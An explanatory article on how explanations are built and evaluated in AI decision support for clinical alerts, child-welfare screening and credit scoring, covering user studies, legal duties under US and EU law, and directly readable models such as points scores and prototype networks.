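# Explanations in AI decision support for high-stakes decisions: how they are made and how they are tested

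## What a decision support system shows its user

A decision support system is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation about a case but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use these systems to spot patients who are getting worse, lenders use them to judge loan applications, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a program works out a formula from past cases instead of following rules an expert wrote. The formula is often too long or complicated for anyone to follow, so developers add an explanation to the prediction, such as a list of weighted factors or a heat map over an X-ray. Because explanations take time to build and read, they are worth including only if people decide better with them than with the prediction alone.

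### From the patient's record to the decision

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studies a system at Stanford Hospital with most of the usual parts. The case data are 31 clinical measures from the patient's electronic record. Every 15 minutes, a commercial model called the Epic Deterioration Index uses them to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the patient will need a rapid response team, move to intensive care, suffer a cardiac arrest or die. When the score reaches 65, the threshold the hospital set, the patient's nurse and physician get an alert recommending that they meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action. The nurse and physician decide what to do, as no particular action is compulsory.

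If the system gives an explanation, it comes between the recommendation and the human decision. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides clinical systems into a back end, where the model processes the record, and a front end, the screen on which clinicians see patient data, alerts, recommendations and sometimes explanations. Most clinicians interact with the model only through this screen.

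The threshold matters because staff have to spend time on the patients whose scores reach it. At Stanford's cutoff of 65, precision and recall were both 20% in the hospital's validation, meaning that about one in five flagged patients went on to need more intensive care, and the system flagged about one in five of all the patients who did. A nurse who receives such an alert has good reason to want more information than the score. Other hospitals tie the threshold to a fixed response. Under the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a British points table for vital signs that runs from 0 to 20, a score of 7 or more requires urgent review by a senior clinician, according to *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*.

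The person deciding may also have information that the model does not use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes the crime's seriousness will leave it out of the decision.

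Real deterioration scores have too many inputs to work through by hand. Take instead an invented one with three inputs, each 0 or 1:

score (in percent) = 5 + 10R + 15P + 5G + 20RP

R is 1 if the patient is breathing fast, P is 1 if blood pressure is low, and G is 1 if the patient is over 75. Every patient starts with 5 points. The RP term adds 20 points only when fast breathing and low blood pressure occur together. A patient with all three signs scores 5 + 10 + 15 + 5 + 20 = 55, a predicted 55% chance of deterioration. The alert threshold is 30.

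| Fast breathing (R) | Low blood pressure (P) | Over 75 (G) | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 55 | yes |

Fast breathing and low blood pressure trigger the alert only when they occur together. Age raises the score but never changes whether the alert goes off. A nurse who sees only "55%, alert" cannot know either fact.

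### When the stakes are high

*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) defines a high-stakes decision as one that could cause a large financial or emotional loss and is costly to reverse. Its example is a homeowner on a riverbank deciding whether to buy flood insurance. Refusing bail also fits the definition, as does leaving a failing patient on an ordinary ward overnight. Unlike the homeowner, though, a judge or doctor who makes a mistake leaves someone else to bear most of the loss.

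Under the European Union's AI Act, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can sometimes ask the organisation that used the system what part it played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, this applies when the decision has legal effects on the person, or affects them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

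People can neglect probabilities even when the stakes are high. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an experiment on risky managerial decisions in which only 22% of participants looked for information about probabilities. Users may therefore pay too little attention to the output of a system that mainly reports a percentage.

Urgency can limit the use of explanations because they take time to read. In its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasons that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It adds that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. One of its examples is software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts staff when a patient is deteriorating. The FDA regulates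 such software as a medical device, partly because of this urgency.

### How, why and in general

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things: an account of how the model reached its output, an argument that the output is correct, and a description of the model as a whole. Much confusion in the field comes from giving users one kind when they need another.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, an early paper by the computer scientist William Swartout, distinguishes describing a program's steps from justifying them. Swartout worked with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could print its steps, such as setting a reduction factor of 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10. It could not print the reason for that step, which is that high calcium makes the heart more prone to dangerous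 rhythms under the drug. The programmer had known the reason but left it out because the program ran without it. When Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program in 1979, they wanted both kinds of explanation; one asked how it calculated a target level, and another asked why anyone would reduce the dose temporarily.

For the invented patient, the account of how the model reached 55 is the sum 5 + 10 + 15 + 5 + 20. An argument that 55 is about right would rely on medical knowledge, such as the fact that fast breathing together with low blood pressure can mean a serious infection or internal bleeding. The general description would cover whose records the developers used and how often past alerts were right.

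*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) calls the medical kind of argument a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was reached. A good justification can therefore accompany a bad calculation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of telling users that the country's best physicians supplied a system's input, which may gain their trust without teaching them anything about the system's limits. Language models can easily produce such arguments, and, as *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out, a model asked to explain its answer runs again and produces more text.

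*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that the law should make justification the standard for protecting people's rights. That seems right for applicants who are refused credit, because they can dispute a bank's reasons but can do little with a model's calculations. A loan officer, however, has to judge whether to trust a particular score, and needs to know what went into it. A justification that would sound equally good for a wrong score doesn't help the officer make that judgment.

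A general description of a model lets users judge whether it suits the people they see. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, but it does not consider this enough. In one of its examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker discloses that the training data covered 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA still concludes that a clinician could not independently review the recommendations, in part because the information provided does not show which variables influenced them.

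### The kinds of explanation

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) sorts explanations by the question a user might ask about the model's output. A feature attribution answers "Why?" by giving each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing these numbers. For images, the attribution is usually a heat map laid over the image to mark the regions that influenced the prediction. A counterfactual explanation answers "How could this have come out differently?" by giving a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the invented patient would score 20 with normal blood pressure, and no alert would go off. Similar-case explanations answer "What else looks like this?" by showing past cases that the model or a search method treats as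 similar to the present one. Language models have added a fourth type, the written rationale, which gives reasons in ordinary prose.

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases. The sum for the invented patient is a local explanation. The formula is a global one, and so is the table of all eight possible patients. A nurse at the bedside mostly wants a local explanation, but a hospital committee deciding whether to buy the system wants a global one.

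Explanations also differ in where they come from. A person can follow the whole calculation of a directly readable model, such as a short points table or a small decision tree. The invented score and NEWS2 are both directly readable. Anyone can check what NEWS2 leaves out, and *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* lists age, frailty and laboratory results among the omissions. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to a model that nobody can read directly. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the model's real calculation. Rudin objects that the match can never be perfect, because a perfect explanation would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary.

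Readable models can still be competitive. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 patient encounters. A machine-learning model, eCARTv5, came first, with a 0.895 chance of ranking a patient who deteriorated above one who did not. The original National Early Warning Score, which does not use AI, had a 0.831 chance and came second at both risk thresholds compared.

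### From MYCIN to language models

Rule-based medical programs go back to the late 1950s, but the idea that they should answer questions about their own reasoning took hold with MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN team, this began as a debugging aid when a programmer added a command that displayed the rule behind the program's current question. The group then wrote a translator from code into English. By 1975 users could type WHY repeatedly to trace the chain of goals behind a question, and HOW to trace a conclusion back to its evidence. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows a session in which a user types WHY when asked whether an infection began in hospital. MYCIN replies with an English translation of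 the rule that needs the answer, listing first the conditions already met. Most models that learn from data contain no such rules to print. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) therefore work from the outside, relating a model's outputs to its inputs, and Grad-CAM (2017) produces heat maps for image networks. Language models have since brought back explanations in fluent English, but readers have no underlying rule to check them against.

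### Three conditions to keep apart

Studies of explanations compare how people work under three conditions. With no support, they see only the case. With AI-only support, they also see the model's prediction and possibly its confidence. With AI and explanation, they see the explanation as well. For the invented patient, they would see the chart in the first condition, the chart and "55%, alert" in the second, and in the third also a note that fast breathing and low blood pressure occurred together.

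Suppose that nurses with the full display catch more deteriorating patients than nurses with only the chart. The improvement could come from the explanatory note or entirely from the 55% prediction. Only a comparison with AI-only support, which shows the prediction without the note, can tell which. Haag's pooled analysis of 33 studies suggests that the choice of comparison matters a great deal. AI with explanation improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, a moderate gain, but by only 0.09 compared with AI-only support (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other, but the larger figure mostly reflects the benefit of predictions, not explanations.

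At Stanford, Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose scores peaked just above 65 with patients whose scores peaked just below it, and estimated that the alert cut escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). They stress that this is the combined effect of the model, the alert and the team meeting. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much the model contributed by itself or what an explanation would add.

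"No support" can also mean different things in different places. Wards across England already use NEWS2, so a trial there that adds a machine-learning score will normally measure the gain over an older score with its own prescribed responses, rather than over unaided judgement. The predictions also have to be the same with and without the explanation. If a developer replaces an unreadable model with a readable one to have something to show, and the new model predicts better or worse, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the changed predictions.

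## Settling what the explanation is for

Developers of medical AI keep using the same few explanation methods, mainly SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) attributes this to the methods' popularity rather than systematic comparison. Few developers ask users first. *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues) found 11 studies on developing explainable decision support for hospitals, and only four had involved health professionals before the design began. Two of those four consulted just two people each at that stage. It makes more sense to start with who will read the explanation and what they will do with it, because the answer rules out many methods before anyone builds anything.

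### Five purposes and their questions

Someone trying to catch a model's errors needs to know why it gave a particular output, and to see the inputs in a form they can check against the case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from 1 to 20. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the score seemed to be high mainly because the records behind it included the child's father. The call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the staff overrode the score. The tool doesn't show the reasons for its scores, so the screener had to guess where the number came from. Often users want to know why a score differs from the one they expected. They then need the few inputs that account for the difference rather than a full list, along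 with anything important that wasn't available to the model.

A user choosing an action needs to know how the patient would change if someone intervened, which can differ from how a model's output would change if an input were different. The invented patient from the previous section would score 20 instead of 55 with normal blood pressure. But a drug that raised the pressure would not stop internal bleeding, so the lower score would be falsely reassuring. To answer the user's question, developers need evidence about cause and effect, such as a treatment trial, because a model that has only learned to predict doesn't provide that evidence.

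A person who has been refused a loan also asks why, and usually wants to know what kept them from being approved. A justification has to give reasons that affected the decision, in words the person understands, and preferably reasons they can dispute or act on.

People need many cases to learn how a model behaves, and the questions they ask are "what if?" and "what else?". The Allegheny staff taught themselves by guessing scores before running the tool, and sometimes by running it twice, with and without one relative, to see the effect. They came to believe, partly wrongly, that more people on a report meant a higher score. That is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but each additional child lowers the score in the model's formula.

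To find out what the model does beyond a single case, and to whom, an auditor needs a global description of the model and error rates for different groups of people. An explanation of one family's score contributes very little.

These purposes can conflict. Allegheny County publishes documentation about its model but tells call staff little about it, because its designers and administrators feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. A display detailed enough for an auditor would make such adjustments easier and would take too long to read for most decisions. A team that wants to serve several purposes therefore probably needs several explanations, shown to different people at different times.

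### What professionals ask for

The fullest accounts of users' needs come from child welfare. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a score much like Allegheny's. The score used 461 inputs to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The researchers first watched the staff work without the score. Teams spent five to ten minutes on a case, much of it listing the factors that raised or lowered the risk and weighing them against each other.

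Three teams then each reviewed seven to nine past referrals, with the model's score shown but not explained. They tended to disregard the score when it clashed with their intuition. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. In interviews, the staff wanted to know why the model gave a particular score, how much each factor mattered, and what could change to reduce a child's risk. Zytek and colleagues point out that the model could not be used to answer the last question because it had not learned causes.

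The researchers built several displays, and 13 screeners tried them on real case descriptions paired with artificial data. Across 73 case analyses, the screeners called a list of factors, each with its contribution to the score, helpful in 91.8% and a what-if tool helpful in 16.4%. Nobody picked the ranking of factors across all cases. The list resembles what the screening teams already did by hand, which may be why they liked it. The first version showed far too many factors, so the researchers cut the default to ten. They left similar past cases out of the test because staff had warned that deciding by resemblance could lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies.

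In Allegheny the score had been in use for about five years when Kawakami and colleagues spent some 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Many wanted to know which factors the tool used and how it weighted them, and some wanted to try out changes. Several also wanted help justifying decisions to the people affected, such as the caseworkers who have to investigate. Other complaints had little to do with explanation. The score predicts removal from home within two years, but staff have to decide whether a child is safe now. Some staff also went along with high scores against their own judgment because they believed managers were watching how often they overrode them.

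The same team showed ten design ideas to 12 of these workers (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*). Six of eight liked a display that showed the factors behind the score beside factors the tool could not take into account. All eight who saw a design for removing or adding inputs expected it to help. Opinion on similar cases was more divided than in Colorado. Six of nine saw some use in them, but one supervisor objected, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case."

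Clinicians also ask for reasons, though not always. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, from physicians to case managers, as they tried a mock-up with three fixed patient cases. They report that clinicians mostly sought explanations when the AI's assessment differed from their own. They support this with a quotation from one participant, who would open the explanation only in that situation. This is weak evidence for a general rule, but it fits what the Allegheny staff said about disagreements. If the pattern holds, an explanation that opens on request would suit these users better than one that is always on screen.

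Another participant in the HIV study had no use for a risk estimate, because the patient's viral load already showed the risk. This clinician wanted something to act on. If the model estimated a 67% risk of treatment failure, with 15 points of it from homelessness, the clinician would ask a social worker to look for housing. That may be good care, but the 15 points only describe how the model calculated its estimate, and don't show that housing the patient would lower the risk.

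Haas and colleagues showed 12 cardiologists, two nurses and an internist in Germany one heart-failure case with three explanations of the same prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP's bar chart first. The counterfactual table interested many of them, but six misread its rows as measurements over time. One cardiologist worried that a row with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give an unsuitable transfusion. A short rule based on two lab values came last, and ten participants found it too simple to tell them much. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) found that psychologists at a Danish online clinic valued seeing the factors for and against a prediction, along with its uncertainty. They also wanted continuing evaluation data, which describes the model's record rather than the individual patient.

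### Why a stated need is weak evidence

None of these studies measured whether anyone made better decisions. The 91.8% figure from Colorado comes from ratings by people who had just used the display, and Zytek and colleagues left the display's effect on decisions to later work. Their screeners' most common reason for trusting the model was that its predictions matched their own judgment. Helpfulness ratings may partly measure this agreement too. If so, an explanation will score highest in cases where the user already agreed with the model and needed the explanation least.

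An explanation can also serve one purpose while harming another. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps diagnosed more accurately than those who saw predictions alone, but overruled the system less often when it was wrong. Interviews would probably not reveal this, because people can't report errors they didn't notice.

The Allegheny tool shows how much users' impressions can differ from measured effects. Some staff thought it gave higher scores to families from disadvantaged racial groups. Rittenhouse (2026) used the tool's introduction to estimate its effect on decisions and found that it had reduced the gaps between Black and White children in investigations and in removals from home. Both could be true, because scores can be unequal and still less unequal than the decisions people made before they had the tool. Staff see their own cases one at a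 time and can't easily see an average over thousands. The study's finding is about the score rather than an explanation of it, but there is little reason to expect people to judge the effects of explanations any better.

It is also uncertain whether the staff needed explanations to catch errors. An earlier analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Kawakami and colleagues cite, found that Allegheny staff could often detect and override mistaken scores without seeing explanations for them. They seem to have used information from the phone calls that the model never received.

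Interviews are still the best way to learn how much time users have, what information they have that the model lacks, and how they misread a draft explanation. Developers can use interviews to decide what to build and test, but not to establish whether the explanation works.

### Who is owed an explanation by law

Some laws require that the person affected by a decision be given an explanation, and others that the organisation or professional using the system be given information. A display that satisfies one kind of law may not help satisfy the other.

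The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for these. The requirement applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Telling applicants that they fell short on the lender's scoring system is not enough. Under the rule's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, which makes fidelity a legal requirement. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

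The commentary accepts various ways of picking the principal reasons from a scoring system. One is to find where the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, and another uses the average of all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as an invented example shows:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
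| Income | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 12 | 13 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 7 points short on time in the job and 4 short on income, so the letter would list time in the job first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 8 and 12, so the letter would list income first. Both letters would be accurate, but the comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to someone who wants to know why they weren't approved.

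The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this right in case C-203/22, after an Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula does not meet this standard, because few people could follow it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual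 explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

This right depends on the decision being automated, and most decision support leaves the decision to a person. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that a doctor's involvement, which is meant to protect patients, may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. However, the court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains. The ruling was about credit, but a hospital whose staff almost always followed a score might face a similar argument.

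Two articles of the EU's AI Act set duties for high-risk systems that bear on explanations. Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation or entitles the patient or borrower to anything.

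Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation, but only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include the triage of emergency patients and credit scoring, but not the detection of financial fraud. Much medical AI counts as high-risk because it is regulated as a medical device, and that classification does not bring it under Article 86. Patients may therefore have a narrower right than Ankolekar's account of the Act suggests.

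The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Article 86 relies on the same classification of high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to help many people before the end of 2027.

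A 2016 US law exempts medical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. These criteria determine what the FDA regulates, but they don't give anyone a right to an explanation. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA made urgency part of the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes one of the FDA's examples, software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which the agency treats as a device. Even an excellent explanation may therefore not exempt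 software used for urgent decisions.

### A specification for the deterioration alert

Suppose a hospital wants to add an explanation to the invented deterioration score, and the score's alerts are right about one time in five, like Stanford's. Before choosing a method, the developers could fill in a table like this one. The times and targets are assumptions they would need to check on the ward.

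| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| User | The patient's nurse, who then speaks to the physician |
| Decision | Whether to call the physician to the bedside now |
| Time available | About 30 seconds to read the alert |
| Purpose | Catching alerts that are wrong for this patient |
| Question | Why did the alert go off? |
| Content | The readings that set off the alert, with their values and times, and a note of what the score leaves out |
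| Legal duty, US | FDA regulation as a device is likely, because the decision is urgent; the credit rules do not apply |
| Legal duty, EU | If the software is a high-risk medical device, Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2028; Article 86 and the GDPR right probably do not apply |
| Measure of success | Fewer needless calls than with AI-only support, with no loss of necessary ones |

The purpose determines most of what the explanation should include. The nurse needs to see that fast breathing and low blood pressure occurred together, and when each was measured. A nurse who knows that the patient had just climbed out of bed at that time can measure the breathing rate again. The patient's age did not set off the alert, so it can go on a second screen. The display should not offer a what-if figure for blood pressure, because a nurse in a hurry could mistake it for treatment advice. The physician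 chooses the treatment next, and an explanation to support that decision would need its own specification.

Success should be measured by both needless and necessary calls, since an explanation that made nurses doubt every alert would also reduce needless calls. Of 100 alerts, about 20 would concern patients who really are deteriorating and 80 would not. Nurses who see only "55%, alert" might call the physician for 16 of the 20 and 50 of the 80. If adding the explanation reduces needless calls from 50 to 40 and necessary calls stay at 16, it has succeeded. If necessary calls also fall, from 16 to 12, nurses make ten fewer needless calls but miss four more deteriorating patients, and the hospital should leave the explanation out, however much the nurses like it.

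## Using a model that can be read directly

The hospital in the last section could explain its alert without any special method because the invented score is short enough to read. Most developers start with a model that nobody can read and add a post hoc explanation. Over 80% of the 31 clinical studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed used this approach. If a directly readable model predicts equally well, the developer doesn't need a post hoc explanation or have to worry about its fidelity, because the calculation itself is the explanation.

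### Points scores

In a points score, each finding has a small whole number and the user adds them up. Dividing the invented score's weights by five gives this table:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Every patient | 1 |
| Fast breathing | 2 |
| Low blood pressure | 3 |
| Over 75 | 1 |
| Fast breathing and low blood pressure together | 4 more |

Each point stands for 5 percentage points of risk, and the alert goes off at 6 points. A patient with all three signs has 11 points, or a 55% risk. The last row is an interaction, an effect that appears only when two findings occur together. Without it, a patient with fast breathing and low blood pressure would have 6 points (30% risk) instead of 10 (50%).

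Doctors have long written such tables by hand. When developers learn one from data, they often fit a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability, and then round the weights. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, show how badly this can go. In data on bank customers who had received a marketing call, rounding turned every weight into zero, so all customers got the same score. Scaling the weights up before rounding keeps more of the inputs but distorts the probabilities. Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, instead searches the whole-number weights directly for the table that minimises

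prediction error + λ × number of rows

Here λ is the price of a row. The method adds a row only if it reduces the error by more than λ.

RiskSLIM produced 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure in the next 24 hours. The data were 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, made by electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. From 87 possible inputs, the method kept six:

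| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any of the standard EEG patterns repeating more than twice a second | 1 |
| Isolated discharges typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns, on one side of the brain or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Extra fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), which gives about 5% at 0 points, 12% at 1, 27% at 2, 50% at 3 and 73% at 4. A patient with an earlier seizure and brief rhythmic bursts has 3 points, so the risk is 50%.

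### One curve per input

A points score usually reduces a measurement to yes or no, so that 21 breaths a minute may count the same as 35. A generalised additive model keeps the measurement and gives each input its own curve:

score = 5 + f(breathing rate) + g(blood pressure) + h(age)

To read the model, a user finds the patient's value on each curve and adds the curves' heights to the starting value of 5. If the heights are 7, 9 and 4, the score is 5 + 7 + 9 + 4 = 25. Models that predict probabilities usually add on a logarithmic scale and then convert the total. A program can fit the model by starting with flat curves and adjusting each curve in turn to reduce the error left by the others, repeating until the error stops falling. Before anyone uses the model, a clinician can look through the curves and question any that make no medical sense, such as one that shows risk falling as breathing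 gets faster.

Separate curves can't represent an interaction. If all eight kinds of patient in the invented example are equally common, the additive formula with the smallest squared error is 20R + 25P + 5G. It is wrong by 5 points for every patient, which is enough to cause a false alert for a patient over 75 with low blood pressure and normal breathing, who scores 30 instead of 25. Developers can fix this by adding a term for the interacting pair of inputs, which users read from a small grid. They have to choose pairs sparingly, because a model with 31 inputs, like the one at Stanford, has 465 possible pairs.

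### Comparing a case with learned examples

Neither method suits images or raw signals, where a single pixel or voltage means nothing by itself. A prototype network picks out typical examples, or prototypes, during training, then classifies each new case by how closely it resembles them. Barnett, Guo and colleagues built one that sorts 50-second EEG recordings into seizures, four other patterns that may be harmful, and "other" (*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, 2022).

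A neural network first turns the recording into a list of 1,275 numbers. The model compares this list with those of 45 prototypes, each a real recording from the training data. Thirty of the prototypes each represent one class, with five per class, and the other 15 represent cases halfway between two classes. The similarity is 64 for identical lists and 0 for unrelated ones. Each similarity raises the score of the prototype's own class and lowers the scores of the other classes, with weights that start at +1 and −1 and change in training. With the starting weights, a similarity of 40 to a seizure prototype and 10 to a prototype of another class would give seizure a score of 40 − 10 = 30. The similarities produce the prediction, unlike in systems that search for similar past cases to display beside it.

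Barnett and colleagues compared their readable network with the unreadable one they had started from. The average AUC, the chance of ranking a case that belongs to a class above one that doesn't, was 0.91 for the readable network and 0.89 for the original. They call the improvement statistically significant, but when they resampled the data by patient, the readable network did better in only 77% of the samples. The readable network also used 50 seconds of signal, while the original was designed for 10. It is safer to conclude only that the prototypes did not reduce accuracy on this task.

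### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones, partly because the explanations can be wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that matches every prediction can misdescribe how the model works, because two formulas can make the same predictions from different inputs. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula containing race to the scores of COMPAS, the re-arrest tool, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the formula could match the scores even if COMPAS never used race.

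People are also more likely to make mistakes when using complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If each input had an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

The rest of the argument is that unreadable models are often no more accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had error rates similar to three rules learned by a program. The rules predict re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model predicted defaults as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin's explanation is that a limited set of data usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection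 of them probably includes a simple one. That is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that every problem has one.

Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable models perform. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, since it would produce the evidence needed for the stronger one. Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies have little reason to sell a model anyone could copy. COMPAS would apparently be readable if its owner published it.

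### Where readable models fall short

*Interpretable machine learning* takes a more cautious view than Rudin: the 2019 paper holds that models that are easier to understand sometimes predict less accurately. Rudin denies only that this always happens, so the disagreement is about how often and by how much. Ustun and Rudin's seizure data show a modest cost:

| Model | Inputs | AUC | Average error in predicted risk (percentage points) |
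|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unrounded | 29 | 0.844 | 2.6 |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 | 2.7 |
| RiskSLIM score with stricter limits | 4 | 0.801 | 2.5 |
| Logistic regression, scaled and rounded | 4 | 0.761 | 12.4 |

Among 1,000 pairs of patients in which one patient had a seizure and the other did not, the 29-input formula would rank about 25 more pairs correctly than 2HELPS2B. The last row shows that careless construction reduces accuracy more than simplicity does. A developer who had tried only rounding might have blamed readability for the poor result. But the table doesn't include a flexible unreadable model, so the full loss of accuracy from using a readable one could be larger.

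In Edelson and colleagues' comparison, a machine-learning model beat the original National Early Warning Score, which experts wrote by hand. A readable score learned from the same records might have closed some of the gap, so the comparison also doesn't settle whether readable models have to be less accurate.

Points tables are harder to use with free text. Ustun and Rudin built a five-row score that identifies spam from how often an email contains words such as "free" and "remove". It ranked emails well, with an AUC of 0.928, but its predicted risks were off by 11.7 percentage points on average, compared with 5.0 or less on their other five public datasets. A word count also doesn't distinguish "chest pain" from "no chest pain". Someone, or another model, must turn a doctor's notes into named findings before a points table can use them.

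A model can also be too large to read, even if its form is readable. The Colorado child-welfare score has 461 inputs, and no screener could add them up during a team discussion. The tool could show only the largest contributions, but the screener would then be reading a summary of the model, much as with post hoc feature attribution.

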